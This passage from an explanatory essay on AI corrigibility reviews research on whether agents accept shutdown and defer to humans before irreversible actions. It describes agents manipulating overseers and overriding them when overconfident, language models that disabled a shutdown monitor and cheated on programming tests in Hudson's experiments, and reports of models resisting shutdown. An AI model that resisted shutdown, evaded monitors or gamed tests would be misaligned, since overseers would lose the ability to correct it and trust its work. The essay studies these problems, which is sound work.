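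An agent with a benevolent goal may still have an incentive to resist human override. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and gives no weight to the chance that an override would correct a mistake. Such an agent sees an override only as a risk to its goal. If the goal is human welfare, the agent has no reason to kill people, but it may have reason to manipulate the few who can stop it.

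For example, suppose the agent serves a million people equally and ten overseers can switch it off. Even if manipulating the overseers destroyed all their welfare, the total would fall by only 0.001%. An agent that expected to raise total welfare by 1% by staying in charge would consider the manipulation well worth it. The calculation assumes that the agent adds up everyone's welfare, and Clark acknowledges that people disagree about how common agents with settled goals will be.

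Clark's agent serves its own idea of welfare. Operators usually want to stay in control, so an intent-aligned system would have a reason not to disable its off switch, but only if it understood that wish and gave it enough weight.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed how uncertainty about what a person wants can give a robot a reason to accept shutdown. Their robot wants whatever is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It has three options:

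- **Act:** bypass the human and carry out its plan.
- **Wait:** tell the human its plan, and let her approve it or switch the robot off.
- **Switch off:** shut itself down, which is worth 0.

Suppose a robot gardener is thinking of cutting down an old tree. It believes there is a 60% chance that the owner would be pleased, which is worth +10, and a 40% chance that she would be distraught, which is worth −20. If she always judges correctly, the expected values are:

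*act* = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

*switch off* = 0

*wait* = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the owner blocks the plan only when it is bad. This holds even if the robot is 95% sure that she would be pleased, since waiting is then worth 9.5 and acting 8.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad.

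They define the robot's incentive to wait as

Δ = E[*π*(*U*) *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where *U* is the plan's value to the human, *π*(*U*) is the probability that she allows a plan of that value, and E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative. In the example, Δ is 6 − 0 = 6.

The robot has this incentive only because it can learn something about *U* from the human's decision. If she pressed the switch at random, the expected value of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, so it couldn't exceed the higher of the two.

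Real people make mistakes. If the owner approves 20% of bad plans and rejects 20% of good ones, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act | Switch off | Wait, owner never errs | Wait, owner errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

The 95% confident robot now acts without asking. With these payoffs, it switches from waiting to acting when its confidence passes about 89%. If the owner erred only 1% of the time, it would wait until it was about 99.5% confident. Better judgement by the owner raises the confidence the robot needs before it acts without asking, but if she is at all fallible, a sufficiently confident robot will bypass her.

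A robot sometimes shouldn't let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But a robot can be confident and wrong. Suppose the robot gardener is 95% sure of its plans when only 60% of them are good. Because it is overconfident, it acts without waiting for its owner to correct it, and does 2 units of harm on average. Waiting would have brought an average benefit of 3.2 units, even though the owner makes mistakes.

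Making the robot doubt everything doesn't solve the problem, because it then gives up good plans along with bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the robot has more available actions. Deference in the game therefore depends on calibrated uncertainty and human competence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also conclude that a robot has a reason to defer to an imperfectly rational human only if the robot is uncertain.

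This complicates the case for putting motivation first. The robot is built to want only what is best for the human, yet it can still disable its switch because it misjudges its own plans. The game also simplifies real life by assuming that asking has no drawbacks and that the human is the robot's only source of information about her wishes. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

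### Errors the robot cannot suspect

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens if the robot's uncertainty doesn't cover the actual error. In his example, the robot knows its reward function except for a number *θ*, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52*θ*, either 2 or −50. But in 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52*θ*, either 2 or 54.

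The faulty robot is uncertain about *θ* and treats the human's orders as evidence about it. But it calculates that the risky action is better for either value of *θ*, so no order, including a shutdown command, changes what it does. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and *θ* is 1, the robot causes a loss of 50. This takes 2.5 off the average result, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does.

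Carey then tried several repairs. Forcing the robot to obey shutdown commands restored a positive average of 0.9, until he gave it a way to avoid the place where the human could issue one. A large reward for shutting down also made a correctly programmed robot shut down. A reward that exactly offset what the robot would lose by shutting down worked if avoiding the button made it worse off, but failed if avoiding the button made it even slightly better off. He concluded that engineers should aim for a small, simple, verifiable shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system has serious errors.

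A robot may also fail to understand why someone gave an order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares robots that always obey with robots that infer a person's preferences from her orders and then act on their own estimate. If the person makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model of her can serve her better by sometimes disobeying. If the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot disobeys too often. For example, a car whose model of its owner includes only time and cost may treat her order to take the slow, expensive coast road as a mistake and take the motorway instead.

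Milli and colleagues found that adding irrelevant considerations to a robot's model made the robot more obedient. They therefore preferred models that include too much over those that include too little, and recommended that robots err towards obedience while their models remain imperfect.

### What the human cannot see

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares.

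In their example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
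|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, saying yes would be worth −1 on average, so she says no. On version 2.0, it would be worth 2 on average, so she says yes. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She still says no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, but the pair now also gain the 3 from running old code on version 1.0. Their average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best they can achieve. So an operator who notices an assistant acting without permission can't conclude that it has bad motives.

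If the assistant could tell the woman everything it had observed, it could always defer to her without loss. But Garber and colleagues show that partial measures can make an AI system defer less, whether they give the human more information, give the system less, or let the two exchange limited messages. This matters for very capable systems, which may know a great deal that their overseers don't and be unable to explain all of it.

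### A broad basin of attraction

Christiano was more hopeful in a 2017 essay also called *Corrigibility*. He claimed that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that an approximately corrigible agent would tend to become more corrigible. It would help developers find and correct its remaining flaws, including flaws in its corrigibility, and would then be better at helping with the next round of repairs. Developers would therefore not need to build a perfectly corrigible agent.

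His argument assumes that operators want to know what their systems are doing and to remain able to change them. An agent trying to satisfy its operator's current wishes would have to understand this, but it wouldn't need a complete theory of human values. Even a fairly crude picture of people should include their dislike of being deceived or locked out of their own machines. By contrast, an agent that maximises a fixed goal has no reason to want that goal corrected, even if it is nearly right.

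If Christiano is correct, developers could begin with a system with imperfect goals and abilities, provided it was corrigible enough to help improve them. That would probably be the strongest reason to work on motivation first.

The basin of attraction around corrigibility, meaning the range of flawed designs that would still accept correction and improve, may be narrower than Paul Christiano hoped. Carey's faulty robot differs from the correct one by a single sign, yet it ignores anyone who tries to correct it. An error of similar size elsewhere in its program might be easy to repair. An agent's closeness to the intended design is therefore a poor guide to whether it is in the basin, which depends on whether the flaw affects how it treats correction. Nobody has measured how broad the basin is for a real system.

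An agent might also become less willing to accept correction as it learns. In the off-switch game, the robot has less incentive to wait for a person's decision as it becomes more certain of what the person wants, and Milli and colleagues found that robots obeyed less as they learned more about a person's preferences. This is harmless if the robot has learned the right preferences. But if its model leaves out something important, it may become more confident without becoming more accurate. Christiano could reply that his agent would defer because the operator wants to stay in control, not because it was unsure about each decision, so it could know what the operator would choose and still leave the choice to them.

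Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, objects that corrigibility conflicts with how capable agents pursue goals. Soares raised the same worry when he argued that an agent can lose a habit of allowing shutdown as it grows more competent. This objection is strongest for an agent whose other goals don't depend on its operator's wishes. Several recent proposals aim for an agent that pursues a goal competently but gains nothing by protecting itself.

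### Safety values above the task

Nayebi's proposal gives an agent five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. waiting for human approval;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding large or irreversible effects;
5. doing its task.

The weights on these scores differ so much that success at the task can't make up for breaking a safety rule. For example, if an agent loses 100 points for acting without approval and everything else together can change its score by at most 50, it never gains by acting without approval.

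Nayebi proves that in a single round, an agent that gives suitable weights to separate scores for safety and task performance will wait for human approval whenever it can, keep its off switch working, tell the truth and avoid unnecessary effects. Doing the task well has lower priority. The result holds even if the human makes mistakes or lacks information, because the agent values waiting for its own sake rather than for what it might learn. If developers train the scores instead of specifying them exactly, the maximum probability of a violation rises in proportion to the errors in the scores and in the agent's planning.

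Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm and that a beneficial agent need not be corrigible. His guarantee that people benefit in the single-round game holds only if the human switches the agent off whenever its plan looks worse than shutdown, and if shutdown itself does no harm on average.

The theorem for longer tasks has a very restrictive condition. It requires three safety margins each to be greater than

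2*B* × *γ* / (1 − *γ*)

where *γ* is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now, and *B* is the largest total score available in one step. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, while *B* is always more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if *γ* is less than one ninth. Such an agent cares so little about the future that it would have little reason to resist shutdown in the first place, whereas the agents that worry researchers are patient ones.

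Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. This matters if someone tampers with an agent after its release, though checks over a limited number of steps are feasible. He regards learning accurate scores as an ordinary machine-learning problem, but goal misgeneralisation can occur during that learning. For example, an agent trained to wait for approval might learn to wait only in situations that resemble its training. He acknowledges that current measures of honesty and side effects work for chat-length exchanges, and that agents working for hours will need better ones.

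### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson's corrigibility transformation changes an existing goal so that the agent gains nothing by avoiding correction. It first gives the agent a way to refuse any update, including shutdown, without penalty. It then scores each action by the reward the agent would have received under the original goal if it had refused, whether or not it actually refuses, and adds a small bonus for accepting.

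Suppose a robot is heading for a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. It can go straight there or detour to press a button that blocks such requests. The example below applies the transformation to this choice, using invented values.

| Robot's choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
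| Block requests first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Block requests first, accept shutdown | 8 | 8.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot goes directly and refuses. If its designers merely forbid refusal, it makes the detour to block requests, because that scores 8 instead of 5. Under the transformed goal, it goes directly and accepts. It receives the score as soon as it chooses an action, and later rewards don't count, so it has no reason to protect its goal for the future.

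Hudson proves that the transformation works for nearly any goal that doesn't value its own survival, and that it doesn't reduce performance until somebody requests an update. The proof assumes that an agent's actions have the same consequences whichever goal it has. Blocking updates must also leave the agent at least slightly worse off, since otherwise it has no reason not to block them. To ensure that new agents are corrigible too, designers must be able to recognise the actions that would create incorrigible ones.

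Hudson tested the idea in simple simulated worlds and then on language models, by describing the transformed goal to them in a prompt. The models were trying to pass programming tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected cheating. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73.4% of cases with their original goal and in 1.0% with the transformed goal. With the transformed goal, they still cheated in 92.2% of cases, so accepting shutdown did not improve the goal itself. The experiment shows that models can follow a description of a corrigible goal, but it does not show that training would reliably give them one.

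Hudson warns that an agent may do serious damage before anyone can correct it, or may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect of something else.

### Agents that don't prefer a longer life

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under six assumptions about an agent's preferences, the agent will reliably prevent its own shutdown if it prefers the outcome it expects from staying on. One assumption is that the agent cares about results and not about whether it tampered with the shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the proof and Thornley's remedy, which is to build agents that prefer one future to another only when both are the same length. Such an agent might prefer collecting ten coins in five minutes to collecting eight in five minutes, but it would have no preference between a five-minute run and a two-minute run, so it would have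 no reason to give anything up to run longer.

Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents in small simulated worlds to choose each available run length equally often and to collect as many coins as possible within the chosen length. The agents did both nearly as well as possible. Thorstad objects that choosing lengths equally often can make agents much less useful. If a short run offered one coin and a long run offered 100, an agent that always chose the long run would collect 100, while one that chose each equally often would average 50.5. Both would receive the maximum usefulness score on the researchers' measure, which compares an agent only with the best result for the same length. Hudson adds that the approach doesn't ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain.

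Thorstad also doubts that the remedy is necessary for preventing catastrophe. Left alone, his dog would prefer to eat something disgusting, but it drops the thing when he tells it to. Similarly, Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. An urgent request is evidence that something may be badly wrong, and a catastrophe would set back many goals. An agent might therefore prefer to stay on until somebody asks it to shut down, and then prefer to shut down.

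Thorstad makes a related objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which suggests that trained agents will probably avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. He finds this implausible because models apply what they learn to new cases, so one that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake. Some leading models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but he considers this weak evidence about catastrophes, partly because clearer instructions reduced or eliminated the behaviour.

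Thorstad shows that the arguments he examines need further assumptions to establish that shutting down a catastrophically dangerous agent would be difficult, but he does not show that it would be easy. His reply to Thornley works for agents that treat a request as evidence or care about human wishes. Carey's faulty robot does both, but it has misunderstood the human's wishes in a way that no order can correct. Models do carry lessons over to new situations, as Thorstad says, but the lesson may be the wrong one, as when the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right.

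## Deferring to humans before irreversible actions

Accepting correction helps only if the harm can still be put right. Shah suggested in 2018 that it would be easy to get a well-motivated system to realise that it should help people understand their values, and take no irreversible, high-impact action until they do. Researchers call it deference when a system that could have acted alone leaves the decision to a human, by asking or waiting.

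If Shah was right, putting motivation first is a much safer policy. A well-meaning system would still make mistakes, but people could later repair most of them. Dai accepted that a system could easily realise it should help, but he doubted that it could tell which actions to hold back from.

### Irreversible by whose standard?

Strictly speaking, every action is irreversible, even drinking a cup of tea. Dai pointed out that when people call an action reversible, they mean that they can undo its effect on whatever they care about. Whether an action is reversible or "high-impact" therefore depends on a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. So a system would need to know a good deal about people's values to work out which actions it should postpone until it knows those values.

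Dai agreed that Shah's rule could work if the system were only slightly unsure what people valued. It could then avoid any action that some plausible utility function counts as irreversible and high-impact. But if the system had little idea what people valued, almost any action might be ruled out. If each candidate utility function ruled out a different, random 1% of actions, about 95% of actions would remain with five candidates, but fewer than 1% would remain with 500.

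His example was a negative utilitarian, someone who thinks that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness. She might conclude that she should spend all her money on stopping the technological progress that leads to space colonisation. Any other use of her money would then be an irreversible, high-impact mistake, so an assistant that took this view seriously could hardly make even small purchases for her.

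Shah replied that he had meant something less exact. He thought the system should avoid actions that would seem crazy to a human and should broadly continue the status quo. He compared the system to an employee, who usually knows when to take the initiative and when to ask the manager. Someone left in charge of a shop knows not to sell the building, and can reorder milk without a theory of the owner's values.

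This is a good answer for ordinary decisions, because the system doesn't have to know what is valuable. It has to predict what people would find alarming, which it can learn from a great deal of human behaviour. But this works best where there are precedents. Shah admitted the future might hold dangers that nobody could infer from the past, and said he did not know how to deal with them. He hoped people would gradually extend what AI systems do, and think for a long time before approving anything with large effects.

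Alex Turner, who was developing a measure of impact, replied that a system could recognise low-impact actions with almost no assumptions about the true utility function. It could check how an action changed its ability to achieve various simple or even random goals. Any loss of value would then come only from the status quo continuing or the system doing something mild, and he expected such losses to be negligible. That seems plausible for a single action, but less so for a long series of them. For instance, thousands of mild changes to what people read and whom they talk to could corrupt their values.

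### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who expect to learn more have a reason to delay an irreversible step, even if they don't otherwise mind taking risks. For example, a council unsure whether to drain a marsh has a reason to wait, because it can still drain the marsh next year but can't undo the draining.

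An AI agent can use the same reasoning to decide when to ask a human. Suppose an agent is considering deleting a company's old archive. There is a 90% chance that nobody needs the archive, in which case deleting it is worth +10, and a 10% chance that somebody does, in which case deleting it is worth −40. Asking a manager who knows the answer has a value of −1.

*act* = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5

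*ask* = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 8

Asking is better because the manager blocks the deletion in the bad case. If the company could undo the harm for 2, acting would be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 8.8, and it would be better than asking.

| Situation | Act | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| The company can't undo the harm | 5 | 8 |
| The company can undo the harm for 2 | 8.8 | 8 |
| The company can't undo the harm, but the agent puts the bad case at 1% | 9.5 (agent's estimate) | 8.9 (agent's estimate) |

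Like the overconfident robot gardener, the agent in the last row means well but doesn't ask. The true value of acting is still 5, so the company loses 3 on average from the agent's mistake. Deference therefore needs competence as well as good intent.

In general, an agent should ask if the probability of the bad case, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the loss from asking. If the bad case would cause a loss of 40 and asking a loss of 1, the agent should ask whenever it puts the probability of the bad case above 2.5%. If the bad case would cause a loss of 40,000, the threshold falls to 0.0025%, so even the overconfident agent would ask. A system can thus be quite wrong about probabilities and still defer when the possible loss is obviously enormous. A system that hasn't thought of the harm at all is more dangerous, because it won't ask however large the loss would be.

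In the second row, if the agent could back up the archive for 0.5 instead of asking, deleting it would be worth 8.3, which is more than asking is worth. A capable agent might be able to make many of its actions reversible this way, but it would have to notice which ones need it.

### Penalties for side effects

Researchers have tried to define irreversibility precisely enough to build into an agent's reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe an agent that has to cross a room quickly and would break a vase by taking the shortest path. Its designers want it to go round the vase. But they can't simply forbid irreversible actions, because an agent asked to make an omelette has to break eggs. So they subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

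*total reward* = *r* − *β* × *d*(*s*; *s*′)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the current state, and *s*′ is a baseline state, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The function *d* measures how far *s* is from *s*′, and *β* sets how heavily that difference is penalized. With a suitable *β*, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the value of the omelette.

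An obvious choice for *d* is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. The trouble is that this gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which asks how many other states the agent has put out of reach:

*d*<sub>RR</sub>(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ<sub>*x*</sub> max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

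*R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from state *s* to state *x*, and is 0 if it can't. The formula averages the loss of reachability over all |*S*| possible states.

Turner and his colleagues proposed a related measure, attainable utility preservation. It replaces the states with a set 𝓡 of goals, and asks how much the agent's ability to achieve each one has changed:

*d*<sub>AU</sub>(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|𝓡|) Σ<sub>*r*</sub> |*V*<sub>*r*</sub>(*s*′) − *V*<sub>*r*</sub>(*s*)|

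*V*<sub>*r*</sub>(*s*) is the most the agent could achieve from state *s* if its goal were *r*. The goals need not include what people want.

A small calculation shows how these measures differ. In this example, the world consists of ten vases, which the agent can break but not mend. Attainable utility is measured using ten goals, each of which is to keep a different vase intact.

| Vases broken | Can't return to baseline | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
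|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |

Under relative reachability, the total penalty rises with each broken vase, but by less each time. Each break halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so the first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty and the tenth adds about 0.001. Attainable utility gives a more natural answer, but only because the list of goals treats each vase separately. A weaker form of Dai's objection therefore still holds. The designers' choice of states or goals determines which changes count as large, even though they don't need to know the true utility function.

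Relative reachability also does not penalize gains. A cleaning robot that copied the keys to every office in a building could reach more states than before and would incur no penalty. Attainable utility penalizes changes in either direction, so it can discourage an agent from acquiring power as well as from destroying things.

The choice of baseline can also give the agent bad incentives. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to stop people from changing anything. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. They also considered comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. An agent that had earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt would then have a reason to put it back and let it break, because the vase would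 have broken without the agent.

One way to avoid both problems is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. But this can miss delayed harm, because a vase the agent has just put on the belt isn't broken yet. Turner and his colleagues therefore predicted what would happen if the agent did nothing more, with and without its latest action, and compared the two predictions at one later moment. Their version misses the harm if the vase breaks after that moment. Krakovna and colleagues instead compared the predictions at every future step.

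In simple grid worlds, both measures avoided these faults when combined with the last kind of baseline. The researchers did not claim a complete solution. A more basic limitation is that doing nothing always gets a penalty of zero, so the measures don't penalize an agent that stands by while a house burns down.

### Learning when to ask

An agent that has no measure of its impact might still learn from a human which actions are safe. Most theory about learning agents assumes that they can recover from any mistake, so they learn by trying everything. This is dangerous when some mistakes are irreversible. If an untried action might lead to either a very good outcome or a disaster, an agent that can learn only by trying it can't tell beforehand whether to take it.

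*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent with a mentor. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what he would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities, which it never observes. The researchers wanted that chance to approach the mentor's as the number of steps grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks falls to zero.

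They first proved that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. In their proof, the possible situations fall into many groups, and knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the agent choose in the others. The agent can't ask about most groups, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess is only slightly risky, but there are so many that a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

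They then proved that the aim is achievable under two further conditions:

- **Similar situations call for similar actions.** If the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it must be nearly as safe in a very similar one. The researchers call this local generalisation.
- **The mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn.** The agent must know a class of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must be one that an agent could learn if no mistake were catastrophic.

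Their algorithm predicts what the mentor would do and usually does it. It sometimes asks the mentor at random to improve its predictions, and it always asks when the situation is too unlike those in which the mentor has already recommended the same action.

The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. If *n* numbers describe each situation and the agent takes *T* steps, the upper bound on the gap between its safety and the mentor's shrinks roughly as *T*<sup>−1/(2*n*+1)</sup>. The upper bound on the number of questions grows roughly as *T*<sup>(4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)</sup>. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for a million steps with *n* = 1, the bounds would be a gap of 0.01 and questions on 10% of steps. With *n* = 10, they would be about 0.5 and 70%. An actual agent might do better, but real situations usually need far more than ten numbers to describe them.

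An agent that only avoids catastrophe may be useless, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that must also do a task well. The paper proved that an agent can eventually earn nearly as much reward per step as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some of its mistakes are permanent and it is never reset. Kosoy proved a related result in 2019 for worlds with a limited number of states. Her agent could eventually do better than its mentor if the mentor took only safe actions and had at least some chance of choosing the best one.

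These theorems support Shah's hope in one respect. The agent starts without knowing which outcomes are catastrophic and never learns this directly, so it doesn't need a utility function before it can defer. It does need a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar situations, which Plaut and colleagues admit is far from trivial. In their example, a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray is normally much like a 3 mm one, but if the risk of cancer rose abruptly above 3 mm, the agent would have to treat the two as very different. The CoinRun agent would have needed to notice that a coin in a new place made a familiar-looking level unfamiliar.

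The agent is also only about as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues say that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to avoid the application. That advice is sensible for surgery but harder to follow for a superhuman system that proposes things no human has ever done. The theorems assume that the mentor has a fixed policy, so they don't cover a mentor whose judgement the system gradually corrupts.

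### The Oversight Game

Real supervisors, unlike an ideal mentor who always answers carefully, choose how much attention to pay. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models that choice too. A fixed policy proposes an action at each step. The AI decides whether to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", and at the same time the human decides whether to "trust" the AI or "oversee" it. The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human oversees.

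The human can't override an AI that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study systems so autonomous that people can't practically intervene by force. Their model extends the off-switch game, described earlier, to a long series of decisions. The AI learns from experience when to defer, instead of deferring because it is uncertain about what the human wants.

The main theorem is that if the AI gains by switching from asking the human to acting on its own in some situation, the human doesn't lose by the switch. The theorem assumes that a single shared quantity tracks what either player gains by changing its own behaviour, and that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the AI and the human the same reward, and then the theorem is obvious, since whatever helps one helps the other.

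The guarantee weakens quickly if the human's and the AI's rewards differ slightly. Suppose each player's reward can differ from a shared one by up to *κ* per step, and each step's reward is weighted *γ* times as much as the previous step's. A change that benefits the AI could then reduce the human's total discounted reward by up to 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), which is 40 when *κ* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.99.

In the experiments, the shared reward includes a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Designers must specify which actions are unsafe in each situation, but not everything people value. Overman and Bayati prove that if a safe way of working together exists, there is one with the least possible oversight. They also prove that neither player can then reduce oversight by changing its behaviour alone without giving up safety.

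That doesn't mean the players will find it. Consider a single decision in which the proposed action is sure to be unsafe. One of the experiments set the penalty for this at 50 and the costs of asking and overseeing at 0.1 each, which gives these shared rewards:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | −50 | −50.1 |
| **AI asks** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The outcome is by far the best when the AI asks and the human oversees. But if the human always trusts the AI, asking only adds a burden, and if the AI always acts without asking, so does overseeing. Neither can improve the outcome alone, so both may stay careless even though they want safety. The same thing happens in an office where nobody raises problems because the manager never reads the reports.

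In the experiments, the players did learn to cooperate. In one experiment, the fixed policy had learned an efficient route through a grid world before the researchers put lava across it. The simulated human knew only how to pick a random action that avoided immediate danger. During training, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the players settled on intervening about 28% of the time.

The other experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant operates tools on vague instructions, such as a request to give guests access to a smart lock that doesn't say who they are or how long they will stay. Over ten training runs, the AI learned to ask at 99.4% of the risky points and only 3.9% of the safe ones. However, a second language model played the human and learned to oversee at 99.8% of the risky points, a higher rate than anyone should expect of a tired person. The researchers had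 also marked the risky points in advance to set the rewards, so the experiment shows that models can learn to defer at dangers people have identified, but not that they can find new ones.

### What developers tell their models

AI companies also write down when their models should check with a human. Anthropic's constitution, which it published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, says that waiting for a human can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It encourages Claude to look for ways to avoid this delay, such as making its choices clear and reversible, or continuing with other work after asking a question. But it tells Claude to be especially cautious about potentially destructive actions, because the moment before such an action is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

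OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, puts more weight on agreement in advance. Its September 2025 version tells an agent to work within a scope agreed with the user, including acceptable side effects and when to stop for approval. The agent should prefer methods with fewer hard-to-undo side effects and try to make its actions reversible, for instance by copying a folder before deleting it.

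Both documents use the same reasoning as the archive example. They tell the model to weigh the drawbacks of asking against the harm it might do, and to reduce that harm by keeping its actions reversible. Both also leave much of this weighing to the model, so they protect people least when the model underestimates a risk.

A fixed rule, such as always asking before deleting anything without a backup, would avoid this weakness but lead to some unnecessary questions. Suppose the agent in the example thinks that every deletion has a 1% chance of going badly. When it is right, acting is worth 9.5 and asking 8.9, so the rule loses 0.6 per deletion. When the true chance is 10%, the rule gains 3 per deletion. The rule is therefore better on average if more than one in six of these deletions are in the riskier group. But people can write such rules only for kinds of action they already know to be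 dangerous.

### The costs of asking

An agent that could finish a job in an hour will take seven if it stops three times to ask a human and waits two hours for each answer. Its owner may well switch to an agent that asks less often. Dai pointed out in 2018 that cautious AI systems would be at a disadvantage against less cautious ones, and Shah agreed that this would make matters harder. Good motivation doesn't remove this pressure, because a company can still instruct a well-meaning system to stop asking.

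Frequent requests for approval also use up the reviewer's attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests a week, and two of them are dangerous. At one minute each, the reviewer spends nearly 17 hours on requests that are almost all harmless, so he may start approving them by habit. If the agent could narrow the list to 20 requests that included both dangerous ones, the reviewer could spend half an hour on each and finish in ten hours. But choosing the right 20 takes good judgement about risk, and the reviewer is there because the agent may lack that judgement.

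Overman and Bayati describe how people could lose control even if no system is hostile. People may come to trust an agent more than they should, or its decisions may become too numerous or complicated for anyone to oversee.

As in the off-switch game, asking is worth less when the human makes mistakes. If the manager in the archive example catches only a fraction *q* of the bad deletions, asking is worth 4 + 4*q*. If he catches fewer than a quarter of them, the company would do better letting the agent act alone.

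An agent's belief that its reviewers are unreliable is not enough reason to bypass them. An agent that overestimates its own judgement will probably consider many reviewers unreliable. A company can test how often its reviewers catch planted errors, and give them fewer requests or more time if they miss too many. That way, the people who will have to live with the result still decide whom to trust.

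Sometimes waiting is irreversible. Imagine a system that controls the gates of a dam during a storm. Opening them will ruin the crops downstream, a loss of 10. The engineer on duty will take an hour to reply, and the system estimates a 20% chance that the dam will fail before then, with a loss of 1,000. The expected loss from waiting is therefore at least 200, compared with 10 from opening the gates. A rule against irreversible actions doesn't help here, since either choice may do permanent damage.

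People can deal with some of these cases by deciding in advance. The engineers could set the water level at which the system may open the gates without asking. The system would still be deferring to human judgement, which people had exercised calmly before the storm. This works only for emergencies that somebody has foreseen. For the others, developers could allow the system to act alone when it believes delay would be disastrous, but it would then have to judge correctly whether it was in an emergency. Kosoy's imagined system, which believed it was in a simulation and had to act to save its user, would have used the same exception.

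## What recent agent incidents show

AI agents have already taken drastic actions that nobody had approved. Users, companies and outside investigators have described such incidents since 2025, and their accounts can test the arguments about motivation and competence on real systems. The same four questions apply to each case:

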